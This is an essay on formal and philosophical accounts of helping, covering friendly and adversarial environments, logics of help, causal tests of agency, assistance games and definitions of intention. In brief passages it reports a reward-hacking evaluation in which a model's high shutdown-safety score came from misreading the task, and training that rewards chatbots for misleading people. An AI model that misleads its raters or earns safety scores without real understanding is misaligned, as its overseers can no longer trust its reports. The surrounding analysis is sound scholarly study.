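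Even this simple friend can do harm. Suppose an agent alternates between the boxes. The forecast always favours the box the agent has just opened, so the friend puts the reward there as the agent moves to the other one. After the first round, the agent never wins. The foe makes the same mistaken forecast, avoids the box the agent has just opened, and so gives the agent the reward every time. If attitude depends on how the environment's reactions change the payoff, the friend is this agent's adversary. If it depends on what the placement rule is for, the friend is still a friend, though an incompetent one. The question does not arise in Ortega and Legg's model, because the dealer responds to the player's actual strategy and cannot misread it.

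Later researchers have used the task mainly to test the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018) used only the room with the foe. They report that Q-learning, a standard learning method, does badly there because it treats the rewards as part of a fixed environment, and that agents do better if they explicitly model the opponent who places the rewards.

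Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the task to four language models without training them on it. The prompts showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but did not explain the aim. GPT-4.1-mini scored 22, Qwen3-235B-Instruct 28, GPT-5-mini 32 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking 38, out of a maximum of about 40. These are good scores, but an overall average does not show whether a model recognised a friend when it met one. A high score can also come from a misunderstanding. In another world in the same set, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high safety score for not avoiding a square that could shut it down, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect.

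### One utility function for two players

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which environment was the friend when they programmed it. Ortega and Legg's definition is supposed to work without that knowledge. They objected that nothing in game theory connects the payoffs of two players, so their model includes only the player's payoffs, which the dealer tries to raise or lower. This guarantees a connection, but the model cannot represent a dealer that has payoffs of its own.

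The Dealer B that cares only about testing its forecasts might give itself a point whenever it puts the token in the box that the player opens. Its points would then equal her utilities, with 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, so it would place tokens exactly as a dealer devoted to her success would. Both dealers would have the same positive β. The model therefore cannot distinguish a dealer that serves the player's goal from one that pursues a goal of its own that happens to coincide with hers.

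Ortega and Legg come close to this point when they look at the game from the dealer's side. They note that a player who reacts to the dealer's placements will appear friendly to a dealer whose goal is a high payoff. But she may only be collecting tokens for herself, and it would be strange to say she was helping the dealer merely because finding them also served its goal.

We also can't interpret the sign of β without knowing what the player wants. In the formula, β appears only multiplied by her utilities, so reversing the signs of both leaves every placement unchanged. A friend with β = 1 whose player has bet on losing therefore places tokens exactly as a foe with β = −1 does when its player wants to win. An observer who knew every placement and the player's whole strategy, but not her utilities, could not tell the friend from the foe.

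Another of Ortega and Legg's experiments shows that whether a friendly environment really helps an agent depends on what the utility function includes. An agent sorts 25 points into two classes, the environment chooses the correct labels, and the agent's utility is the number of points it gets right. When the environment is friendly and both sides can adapt, the labels and the agent's answers come to match almost perfectly. An examiner could do something similar by changing the answer key to match a pupil's answers. This would help a pupil who wanted only a high mark, but not one who wanted to find out whether she understood the subject.

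Ortega and Legg could reply that the player does not need to know any of this to decide which box to open, because she should play the same way against any two dealers who place tokens in the same way. This holds as long as her goal stays the same. If she bets on losing but keeps opening box 1, the forecast-testing dealer still puts the token there on 64% of rounds. Its β, measured against her new utilities, has gone from 1 to −1, although nothing about the dealer has changed.

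## Systems that respond to another's goal

An experimenter can tell whether a dealer follows the player's choices or her wishes by changing what she wants while she keeps playing the same way. For example, two dealers could both have β = 1 in Ortega and Legg's formula and a habit of using box 1 on 40% of rounds. The matching dealer tries to put the token in whichever box the player opens, while the goal-following dealer tries to give her what she wants.

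At first she wants tokens and always opens box 1, so she succeeds on 64% of rounds with either dealer, as she did with the friendly dealer in the earlier simulation. Then she bets a friend that she will lose, so she now wants the empty box. She tells both dealers this but keeps opening box 1.

With the matching dealer, the token is still in box 1 on 64% of rounds, so she gets the empty box on only 36%. With the goal-following dealer, a token in box 1 is now worth 0 to her and a token in box 2 is worth 1, so the formula gives box 1 a weight of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and box 2 a weight of 0.6 × e = 1.631. Box 1 is therefore empty on 1.631 / 2.031 = 80% of rounds.

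| | She wants the token | She wants the empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Matching dealer | 64% | 36% |
| Goal-following dealer | 64% | 80% |
| Dealer that keeps to its habit | 40% | 60% |

The rise from 64% to 80% comes from the shared habit, not from the goal-following dealer trying harder. The habit favours box 2, which hurts a player who opens box 1 in search of tokens and helps one who opens it hoping to find nothing. The goal-following dealer adds 24 percentage points before the swap and 20 after it, compared with a dealer that keeps to its habit. On the same comparison, the matching dealer adds 24 points before the swap and subtracts 24 after it.

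This goal-swap test works only if the player keeps her strategy fixed and the dealer can learn about her new goal. If she had also moved to box 2, the matching dealer would have moved the token too, and an observer might have thought it was responding to her bet. If the dealer had no way to learn about the new goal, the test could not distinguish a dealer that ignores her wishes from one that would have served them had it known. Passing the test shows that a dealer responded to her goal, but not why it did so. A confidence trickster who lets his victims win at first would also pass.

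### A guarantee for someone who tries

Bottazzi and Troquard build the helpee's goal into their definition of help. In their logic, a helps b to achieve g if a brings it about that g holds if b tries for it, and b does try. They write this as:

[a : b]g = E_a(A_b g → g) ∧ A_b g

The operator E_a means "a brings it about that". If a brings about g, then g is true. But a cannot bring about something that is true whatever happens, such as that it will either rain or not rain.

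A_b means "b tries to bring it about that". The logic allows people to try and fail, and also to bring things about by mistake, without trying. The arrow is the weakest kind of "if … then", which is false only when b tries for g and g does not happen. The symbol ∧ means "and".

Help of this kind always works. If a has brought about the conditional, the conditional is true, and b is trying, so g must hold. Replacing E_a with A_a gives tentative help, like that of the assistant with the juggling ball.

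The rule against bringing about trivial truths excludes one kind of false helper. Suppose a man claims to have ensured that if his neighbour opens her door, it will be open. That would have been true without him, so he has not brought it about. Bottazzi and Troquard call this "faked assistance" and prove that it can never be effective. A helper has to guarantee that someone will succeed if she tries, and a guarantee that applies only once she has succeeded adds nothing.

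Bottazzi and Troquard test the definition on an example from the logician Dag Elgesem, who described watching his one-year-old son learn to use a spoon. Sometimes the boy gets the food into his mouth, and when he misses, his father puts it there. In the notation, the father's help is E_father(A_boy fed → fed) ∧ A_boy fed. Bottazzi and Troquard think the father is helping throughout the meal, even when the boy manages alone and the father never moves. They also think a man is helping when he reaches for his keys as his partner gets to the door, even though she finds hers first and opens it.

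On a comparative view of benefit, the father doesn't benefit the boy on those occasions, because the boy would have been fed without him. Bottazzi and Troquard can distinguish these cases, since they call help "decisive" when the helpee does not bring about the result himself. But they think the core of helping is being prepared to supply whatever is missing. This fits ordinary usage, since people say that a partner holding the rope is helping a climber even on a day when the climber doesn't fall.

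Elgesem had used the meal to argue that the boy brings it about that he is fed, even though he would have been fed anyway. Bottazzi and Troquard explain this with a distinction from the philosopher John Martin Fischer. If a faulty car turns right whether the driver steers right or left, a driver who steers right still guides it to the right. She has what Fischer calls guidance control, but not regulative control, which would require a real alternative.

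The example also exposes a weakness in the formula. Suppose the boy feeds himself while his father is asleep. "If he tries, he is fed" is still true, because he tried and was fed. The only difference is that the watchful father brought this about and the sleeping father did not, so only the operator E_a can distinguish them. The axioms restrict how E_a behaves but do not settle which of the two fathers satisfies it. Bottazzi and Troquard accept that their logic is abstract, and they leave out time and change.

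This matters more for the footballer who deflects the ball into his own net. They count him as helping the attacker because they take a broad view of what an action is directed at, on which the end of an activity can be simply where it finishes, whether or not anyone wanted that. If so, the defender qualifies as a helper, but it is hard to see which movement with a result would not qualify. If the end is what the activity is organised to achieve, the defender doesn't qualify, because he was there to keep the ball out. This stricter reading seems closer to what makes the watchful father a helper.

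In another of their examples, two cars are side by side in heavy traffic. Whenever the driver on the right tries to move into the left lane, the driver on the left speeds up slightly to stop him. The formula becomes E_L(A_R left → ¬left) ∧ A_R left, where "left" means that the right-hand car gets into the left lane and ¬ means "not". Bottazzi and Troquard call this control over another person's action but not help. The driver on the left pays far more attention to the other driver's goal than the defender paid to the attacker's, but he does so to frustrate it. The formula for help excludes this case because it requires the result to be the one the helpee is trying for.

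### A helper who never looks

A helper can satisfy the definition without paying any attention to the person he helps. Bottazzi and Troquard show this with a light and three push-buttons. One person, a, has buttons 1 and 2, and the other, b, has button 3. The light is on when button 1 is pressed together with button 2 or 3. Only b cares about the light, and she presses button 3 when she wants it on.

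Suppose that *a* always presses button 1, whatever he believes about *b*. When *b* tries to turn on the light, it comes on, so *a* has successfully helped her. Whether the light is on depends on what *b* is trying to do, but *a* would have pressed the same button if she had wanted darkness, so he is not goal-responsive by the goal-swap test.

But b gets the result she wants under either goal. If she wants darkness, she doesn't press button 3 and the light stays off. So a gives her control over the result. A dealer could do the same for the player by using glass boxes. She could then choose the token or the empty box, whichever she wanted, wherever the dealer put the tokens. The goal-swap test would not detect this, because it requires the player to keep opening box 1, which prevents her from using the control the glass gives her. A dealer that fails the test may therefore still be serving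 her goals, by leaving her free to pursue them.

Bottazzi and Troquard add an operator Bel_a, for "a believes that", to describe helpers who do respond to another's goal. In one variant, a guarantees the result g if he believes that b is trying for it (E_a(Bel_a A_b g → g)). The other adds the condition that b is in fact trying (E_a((A_b g ∧ Bel_a A_b g) → g)). Each variant has a matching rule for the buttons.

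| What a does | b tries, a believes it | b tries, a doesn't believe it | b doesn't try, a believes she does | b doesn't try, a doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses 1 | On | On | Off | Off |
| Always presses 1, and presses 2 when he believes b is trying | On | On | On | Off |
| Presses 1 only when he believes b is trying | On | Off | Off | Off |

Only the unresponsive rule turns on the light exactly when b wants it. Under the other two, what a does depends on his beliefs about b's goal. When those beliefs are wrong, one rule turns on a light that nobody wants, and the other leaves the light off while b presses her button. Responding to someone's goal is an advantage only when a fixed arrangement can't serve every goal she might have, as when the token has to go in one of two closed boxes.

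In an advertisement for a chocolate bar, a jogger finishes his run and stretches by leaning on his sports car, which is parked near a cliff. A passing truck driver thinks the man is trying to push the car over the edge, so he stops and pushes it over for him. Bottazzi and Troquard say that there is "an aspect of helping behavior" in this, and they call such cases subjective help. The driver responded to a goal that he had imagined. He tried to help and produced the result he was aiming at, but nobody was better off or closer to anything they were trying to do.

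They use the same variant for the experiments by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, in which an adult carrying magazines bumps into the closed doors of a cabinet and a toddler opens them. The adult was following a script and may not have been trying to put the magazines away, so the experiment can establish only that the toddler opened the doors believing that the adult was trying to.

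### Help as the glue of a group

In *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, Troquard (2025) uses the same formula to define when a group has done something together. Each network in his account consists of links within the group from a helper to a helpee, either of which may be several people. The group brings about a result if every link in some permitted network is an instance of successful help towards that result.

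When three people lift a piano, for example, each helps the other two. If p means that the piano is off the ground, then under the definition all three are trying to lift it, and each has brought it about that it rises if the other two try. Nobody needs to have lifted it alone. The formula allows this even for two people, because a can successfully help b to achieve g when neither has brought about g individually.

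Troquard's other example is the running joke in the *Peanuts* comic strip in which Lucy offers to hold a football for Charlie Brown to kick. He always runs up and misses. He is clearly trying, so if Lucy isn't helping him, she must have failed to bring it about that he kicks the ball if he tries. Usually she pulls the ball away at the last moment, but in a strip from November 1952 she holds it so tightly that he can't kick it. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it includes what she brought about for him but not what she meant to do.

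Troquard's formula for helping contains neither an intention nor a goal on the helper's side, which fits poorly with his own starting point. He introduces helping as one kind of prosocial behaviour, which he defines, following the psychologist Daniel Batson, as covering only actions "intended to benefit" other people. He also remarks that the helper's goal is for the result to hold if the helpee tries. Yet the person who absent-mindedly leans on button 1 still satisfies the formula. Raimo Tuomela's definition, by contrast, requires both an intention to contribute and the helpee's acceptance.

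### What would make a dealer behave differently

The logic also assumes that the helper is an agent, someone or something that can bring things about. If a dealer is a machine, that assumption needs an argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance (1987) offers a relaxed standard. As *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises it, an agent is anything whose behaviour we can usefully understand as trying to achieve some objective. By this standard, Dealers B and C are both agents if it is useful to think of them as trying to do something. But as long as the player wants tokens, we can predict both dealers' behaviour equally well by supposing that they are trying to give her tokens, so usefulness alone does not show which objective a dealer has.

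Kenton and colleagues want a definition that would let an experiment settle whether a system is an agent. They object to an earlier formal proposal by Orseau, McGill and Legg, under which a system is an agent if naming an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. If a system only ever chooses between two options, the description is already about as short as it can be, so naming an objective can hardly shorten it. The proposal also relies only on what a system actually does, which can mislead. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would have been no bigger if the pipe had been wider.

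They therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (what game theorists call a strategy) if their actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets prices for profit is an agent because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent because it would not adapt.

Their main illustration is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability only 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, 0.30. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left reverses these figures, and a mouse that knows this will go left. Making the ice so slippery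 that the mouse usually goes the wrong way also reverses them.

An ordinary causal diagram of this situation has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues pair each with a mechanism variable, which determines how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the one for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side, and the one for the choice is the mouse's policy. Unlike a rock, the mouse is an agent, because its policy depends on the other two mechanisms.

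The experimenter has to change a mechanism in a way the system can discover, and keep the change in place for enough trials that the system could learn from it. If someone moves the cheese once, after the mouse has formed its habits, the mouse will go to the wrong square, but this doesn't show that it wasn't seeking the cheese.

The method can also be used to identify the mouse's goal. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same everywhere. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure that uses the results of such experiments to label each variable as a decision, an objective or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents choose the best policy available and do not change it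 without a reason.

Whether a borderline case counts as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that produced it does count. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained AI systems similarly. When a program learns its policy by trial and error, that policy is usually fixed after training, so the training process is an agent but the finished program generally is not.

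### Three dealers and three changes

The causal definition adds a third experiment for the dealers. Suppose the dealer drops each token down one of two chutes, and an experimenter crosses the chutes so that the one for box 1 now leads to box 2. The experimenter leaves them crossed long enough that any dealer checking where its tokens land could notice.

| | The player's strategy changes | Her goal changes but she plays as before | The chutes cross |
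|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer A | Carries on as before | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |
| Dealer B | Follows her to the other box | Carries on as before | Changes chutes if it learns from where tokens land |
| Dealer C | Moves the token so that she still gets what she wants | Moves the token, if it can find out her new goal | Changes chutes if it learns from where tokens land |

Dealer A resembles the rock. Its habit may suit the player perfectly, but nothing that happens to her or to the chutes would alter it. (If Dealer A is a person, he is of course an agent in other respects. He would presumably adapt if someone moved his lunch.)

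Whether Dealers B and C are agents depends on the last column. Take the version of Dealer C that looks up the player's stated wish in a fixed table, and suppose that the table also lists her usual box and names a chute. It passes the goal-swap test, because its placements change in her favour when her wish changes. But when the chutes cross, it keeps using the same table and gives her the opposite of what she asked for, for as long as she plays. Its placements vary with what it reads, but its policy, the rule that maps what it reads to a placement, never changes. So a system can be goal-responsive without being an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. The reverse is also possible, as with a Dealer B that watches where its tokens land.

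Each of the three experiments changes one link in the same causal chain. The dealer's choice of chute determines which box holds the token. That box and the one she opens determine whether there is a match, and her goal determines whether a match counts as success. Dealer B adapts to changes in any link up to the match, while Dealer C also adapts to changes in the last link, which the goal-swap test changes.

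Kenton and colleagues' method for identifying objectives suggests a further test. Suppose the player stops caring what is in the box, and both dealers know it. A Dealer B that learns will still follow her from box to box and correct for crossed chutes, because it was pursuing the match. Dealer C no longer has any reason to do either. But the result depends on what the experimenter measures. If the causal diagram omits an objective, the procedure labels whatever leads directly to that objective as the objective instead. An experimenter who recorded only whether the token and the player's box matched would conclude that Dealer C was pursuing matches too.

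### Assistance games

Some AI researchers have tried to design systems that respond to a person's goal from the start. Their usual framework is the assistance game, which Fern and colleagues introduced in 2014 as the "hidden-goal MDP" and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe it as a game between a human and an assistant who act in the same world and receive the same reward:

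R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ is the human's goal. Only the human knows θ. The assistant has to choose its actions based on what has happened so far, including everything it has seen the human do.

Both players' reward depends on θ, so an assistant that plays well must act differently for people with different goals, as far as it can tell the goals apart. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with the standard way of training chatbots, in which people rate a system's answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. People sometimes approve of unhelpful answers, so that method can reward a system for misleading them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so an assistant that is unsure of the goal has a reason to find out more.

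Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The human has a particular house in mind, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier researchers had studied assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns a point, and each mistake loses one.

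PPO, a standard learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict what the human will do and which actions will earn points, and uses those predictions to plan. The researchers tested both on new houses with a simulated human.

| | Share of the house finished | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
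|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

Some of this help did not require the assistant to work out the person's goal. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the house, whereas adding the final decorations takes a lot. An assistant that always dug foundations would be useful to almost everyone, for the same reason that Dealer A is useful to players who like box 2. In another episode, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it took down the others. This is better evidence that the assistant was responding to the person's goal.

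An assistant of this kind would fail the goal-swap test if the player kept quiet about her bet, because it observes only her actions, not θ, and her actions would be the same as before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove a general version of this point in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). If a person is equally likely to take an action under either of two goals, a robot that sees the action learns nothing about which of the two she has. For example, a robot that was 90% sure she wanted tokens would still be 90% sure after seeing the action.

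They also show that a robot can get stuck even when actions do carry some information. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked up. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, while the squat shape needs both at the side. The person places a block and then the robot does. The robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were building alone. If she wanted the squat shape, she would certainly start at the side, and if she wanted the tall one, she would start at the side half the time. Let b be the probability that the robot initially gives to the squat shape. After it sees her place a block at the side, this becomes:

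b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the new probability is a third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she starts on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape, puts its block at the side and completes that shape too. Whenever b is below a third, a person who wants the squat shape cannot get it. The designers meant the robot to serve her goal, yet it produces the same shape whichever goal she has. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that she cannot correct it in time.

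Their remedy is a robot designed on the assumption that people choose actions partly for what those actions reveal. It models a person who knows that she is working with the simpler robot and that this robot sometimes chooses at random. If b is 0.2 and the simpler robot's randomness is moderate, a person who wants the tall shape can expect 1.76 points by starting on top and 1.32 by starting at the side, because a block at the side gives the robot more chances to guess wrong. A person who wants the squat shape does better by starting at the side. The improved robot therefore interprets a block at the side as "squat" and a block on top as "tall". People can now get either shape, and they can signal which one they want without losing points.

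The two-box player could also use a signal like this. If a dealer favoured box 2 and did not respond to her choices, she would open box 2 to find tokens and box 1 to avoid them. A dealer that expected her to signal could treat "always box 2" as a request for tokens and "always box 1" as a request for empty boxes. She would lose little by following this convention, because a sufficiently responsive dealer can give her the result she wants at either box.

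But signalling works only if the person knows how the robot interprets her moves. Someone who wants the tall shape and gives no thought to the robot will start at the side half the time. The improved robot will then put its own block at the side and build the squat shape. The simpler robot, with b at 0.2, would have built the tall one. Other researchers have doubted the value of such robots for this reason. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even when the robot is wrong about people, it responds more to what they do, which gives them more control over the result. That is an advantage for people who can learn how the robot reacts. Their evidence so far comes from proofs and calculations for the block-building task, without human participants.

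Assistance games also pose a problem for the causal definition of agency. Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to one and found that it attributed the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent. The procedure groups decisions by their purpose, and every decision in an assistance game serves the same reward. They regard this as an error and hope to correct it, perhaps by accounting for the robot not knowing everything the human knows. Until they do, the more closely a robot's objective matches the person's, the less the procedure can show that one is helping the other.

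## What an intention to help is

In an assistance game, both players work for the same reward, so the payoffs alone do not show which of them is the helper. In ordinary life, we can usually tell by asking whose goal it was. If a woman is struggling with four suitcases and a man with nothing to carry takes two of them, the journey is hers and he has joined in. Raimo Tuomela's definition of help, from 2000, suits cases like this. As Bottazzi and Troquard quote it, someone helps another person to achieve a goal if and only if:

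1. the helpee acquired the goal autonomously;
2. the helper intends to contribute to her achieving it, and carries out that intention; and
3. she accepts this.

The first condition excludes coercion. If a robber forces a shopkeeper to empty the till and then holds the bag open for him, the shopkeeper now wants to get the money into the bag, and he accepts the assistance. But he has that goal only because of the robber, so the robber is not helping him.

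Tuomela himself thinks the definition is too strong. Bottazzi and Troquard want a more general one and object to the second and third conditions.

Bottazzi and Troquard object to requiring an intention partly because people sometimes help on impulse. If an adult accidentally drops something and reaches for it, a child of 14 to 18 months will often hand it back. Whether the child meets Tuomela's condition depends on whether an impulse is a kind of intention, and Bottazzi and Troquard prefer a definition that works either way. But an intention need not come from deliberation. A driver who brakes for a cyclist intends to avoid hitting him, even if she didn't think about it first.

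Suppose a man who cannot throw hurls a rope towards a drowning woman, and by a fluke it lands in her hands. We might doubt that he saved her intentionally, because a fluke may not count as carrying out an intention, but he certainly intended to save her.

Unwitting help is a more serious problem. The defender who deflects the ball into his own net has no intention, even in a loose sense, of contributing to the attacker's aim. Anyone who thinks the defender helped has to give up the second condition. In a working note that Bottazzi and Troquard quote, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Dean Zimmerman require a purpose only from the person being helped. If Jones helps Robinson to do something, Robinson must know what he is doing, whether or not Jones does. The attacker was trying to score, so the football case counts as help. But so does the case of Dealer A, whose habit happens to suit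 a player who is looking for tokens. If only the person being helped needs a purpose, we can't distinguish a dealer who does something for the player from one whose habits happen to suit her.

The third condition is harder to defend. A donor can pay off a student's rent arrears without her knowing, and a passer-by can give first aid to an unconscious man. Help can even be unwelcome, as when the three-year-olds overrode an adult's request for the wrong object. Acceptance makes more sense as a condition on cooperation, which was Tuomela's larger subject. The man cannot share the carrying if the woman refuses to let go of her suitcases, but he can still help her by holding the train door.

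Without the third condition, Tuomela's helper is someone who intends to contribute to another person's goal and does so. This definition is still demanding, because people often knowingly contribute to each other's goals without intending to.

### Two co-authors

Salice and Satne describe two philosophers, Alba and Simon, who work in the same department and hardly know each other. Over coffee they come up with an idea for a paper and agree to write it together. Their arrangement fits what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls shared cooperative activity, which has these features:

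- Alba and Simon each intend that the two of them write the paper, and each would be free to drop the plan if the other did.
- Each intends this to happen partly because of the other's intention. If Alba hypnotised Simon into writing his half, they would not be cooperating.
- Each intends their individual plans to fit together. Alba takes the introduction and the first part, and Simon takes the second.
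- They both know all this, and each knows that the other knows it.
- Each keeps track of what the other is doing and adjusts to it, so that the paper gets finished.

Bratman argues that people in this position are committed to supporting each other, because it would be irrational not to. Suppose Alba reads Simon's part and sees that his conclusion doesn't follow. The bad argument keeps her from writing the paper she intends to write, so she takes the time to fix it. She knows that Simon will benefit too, since the finished paper will satisfy both of their intentions.

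Salice and Satne call this indirect help. Alba intends to get the paper written and foresees that this will give Simon what he wants, but she needn't have any intention about his goal. Help is direct when the helper intends to contribute to the other person's goal. Alba might form that intention because she likes Simon, because she believes in helping people, or because she wants a good reputation in the department. Agreeing to write a paper doesn't by itself give her any of these reasons, so Salice and Satne say that direct help between co-authors needs both the shared project and some further motivation.

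This is why their distinction between direct and indirect help is different from the one between altruism and selfishness. If Alba repairs the argument to improve her reputation, her help is direct but selfish. If she wants the paper published only because it will persuade hospitals to treat patients better, her motive is altruistic, but her help to Simon is indirect because he is not one of the people she is acting for.

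Salice and Satne think that even indirect help is intentional. They rely on another of Bratman's claims, that if we intentionally do something we believe will have a certain result, and it does, we bring about that result intentionally too. For example, someone who makes mayonnaise knowing that it will make a mess of the kitchen makes the mess intentionally, although she didn't intend to make one.

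They acknowledge that this is controversial. Knobe's chairman case is a difficulty for it, because most people denied that the chairman had helped the environment intentionally. Knobe's participants were also much readier to call the chairman's harm intentional than his help, so the mess in the kitchen, which is an unwelcome side effect, is weak support for a claim about helping. Alba's help is indirect either way, because whether it is indirect depends only on what she intends.

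Salice and Satne contrast writing the paper with building a bridge. Alba and Simon now live in a small alpine community, which decides at a meeting to build a bridge over a brook. Alba missed the meeting and has no strong feelings about the bridge. The community asks her to list the materials and Simon to find suppliers. Here a single intention, the group's, gives each member a reason to do her part. Either co-author could abandon the paper if the other did, but Alba should carry on with the bridge as long as the community still intends to build it, even if Simon has lost interest.

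Salice and Satne argue that if Simon can't find a supplier, the problem is "ours", and Alba intends to solve it as the group's problem. Simon's goal is part of the group's goal, and anyone who intends a whole also intends its parts, so Alba intends to contribute to his goal. Her help is direct, and the group's intention is enough to explain it.

The step from intending the whole to intending its parts is questionable. Simon's section is also part of the paper, so by the same principle Alba ought to intend his success in the paper case too. Salice and Satne could reply that the co-authors have two separate intentions that one paper would satisfy, whereas the villagers share one intention. But even in the village, Alba may care about the materials and not about Simon. If the community gave his job to someone else, she would want that person to find a supplier just as much.

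### Taking on another person's utility

According to *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra, 2023), adults conceive of a helper as someone who aims to increase the utility of what another agent is already trying to do, by making it less costly or more rewarding.

They describe this as a second-order goal, because the helper's goal refers to someone else's. In a puppet show that researchers have used with infants, a lion struggles to open a box with a toy inside, and a dog opens it. The dog's goal was second-order if it wanted the lion to be able to reach the toy, but it could have made exactly the same movements if it just wanted the box open, a goal that has nothing to do with the lion.

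Ullman and colleagues built a mathematical model of this idea in 2009, in which the helper maximises the helpee's expected utility, based on its own model of what she is trying to do. Powell argued in 2022 that people may understand social actions such as helping with the same reasoning about costs and rewards that they apply to someone acting alone. In a simple form, the helper's utility is:

U(helper) = w × U(helpee) − c

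Here c is the helper's cost of acting, and w is a positive number for how much weight the helper gives to the helpee's utility. Suppose the toy is worth 10 to the lion, and opening the box costs the lion 6 alone but only 1 with the dog's help. The dog's help then raises the lion's utility from 4 to 9, a gain of 5. If helping costs the dog 2, it is worthwhile for the dog when 5w is more than 2, so w has to be above 0.4. If the same help cost the dog 20, w would have to be above 4. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues make a similar point about observers, who may conclude that a helper greatly values someone if he takes on a large cost to give her a small benefit.

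This formula closely resembles the one Ortega and Legg use for a friendly dealer. If we take the parts of their quantity J that the dealer controls and multiply them by β, we get β times the player's expected utility, minus the penalty for departing from habit. So β corresponds to w, and the penalty corresponds to the helper's cost.

The formula is not enough to establish an intention because, like Ortega and Legg's model, it also fits the dealer that only tests its forecasts, as long as the player wants tokens. According to Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues, a helper's goal must depend on the goal the helper attributes to the helpee, and this dealer's goal does not.

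The weight w also doesn't specify the helper's motive. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues point out that the reward for helping may be indirect, such as the well-being of relatives, a favour in return or a better reputation. A dealer who earns a commission on the player's tokens could therefore have the same w as one who is fond of her.

Some of what adults call help fits this account less well. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues mention someone who hands over a tool before the other person knows she will need it. The recipient isn't yet trying to do the job the tool is for, so under Bottazzi and Troquard's definition the help could begin only once she started. They also mention a mother who puts a scarf and hat on a child who is impatient to play in the snow, which promotes his welfare but frustrates his immediate goal. We could let U(helpee) stand for welfare instead, but then a helper could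 satisfy the formula while obstructing everything the helpee was trying to do.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

Whether Alba's help was direct depended on which results she acted to bring about and which she merely foresaw. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to tell. Roughly, someone intends an outcome of his action if he would not have taken that action had it made no difference to the outcome. To work out what he would have done, they assume he maximises expected utility, given how likely he thinks each possibility is and how much he values each possible result.

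Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this idea into a definition of intention that they hope to apply to AI systems. Researchers often avoid discussing the intentions of these systems because they have no agreed account of what an intention is. The definition covers the intention with which someone acts, not a plan for the future. In its simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

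For example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, even though he foresees it, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

We can apply this to three dealers. The token is lying on the table, and the player, who wants it, is about to open box 1. Each dealer can put the token in box 1, which takes 1 unit of effort, or leave it where it is. If he puts it in the box, she wins and the table is tidy. The first dealer wants her to win and values that at 3. The second gets a tip worth 3 if she wins, and the third values a tidy table at 3.

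| | Puts the token in box 1 | Leaves it | Leaves it, but she wins anyway | Leaves it, but the table gets tidied anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants her to win | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gets a tip if she wins | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Wants a tidy table | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All three dealers put the token in the box. If someone else slipped a second token into box 1, the win would be guaranteed without their help. The first two dealers would then do at least as well by leaving the first token alone, so they intend the win. The third would still want to clear the table, so he doesn't intend her to win, even if he knows that she will. Under Salice and Satne's working definition, he helps her as long as he predicts the benefit, but under Tuomela's he does not.

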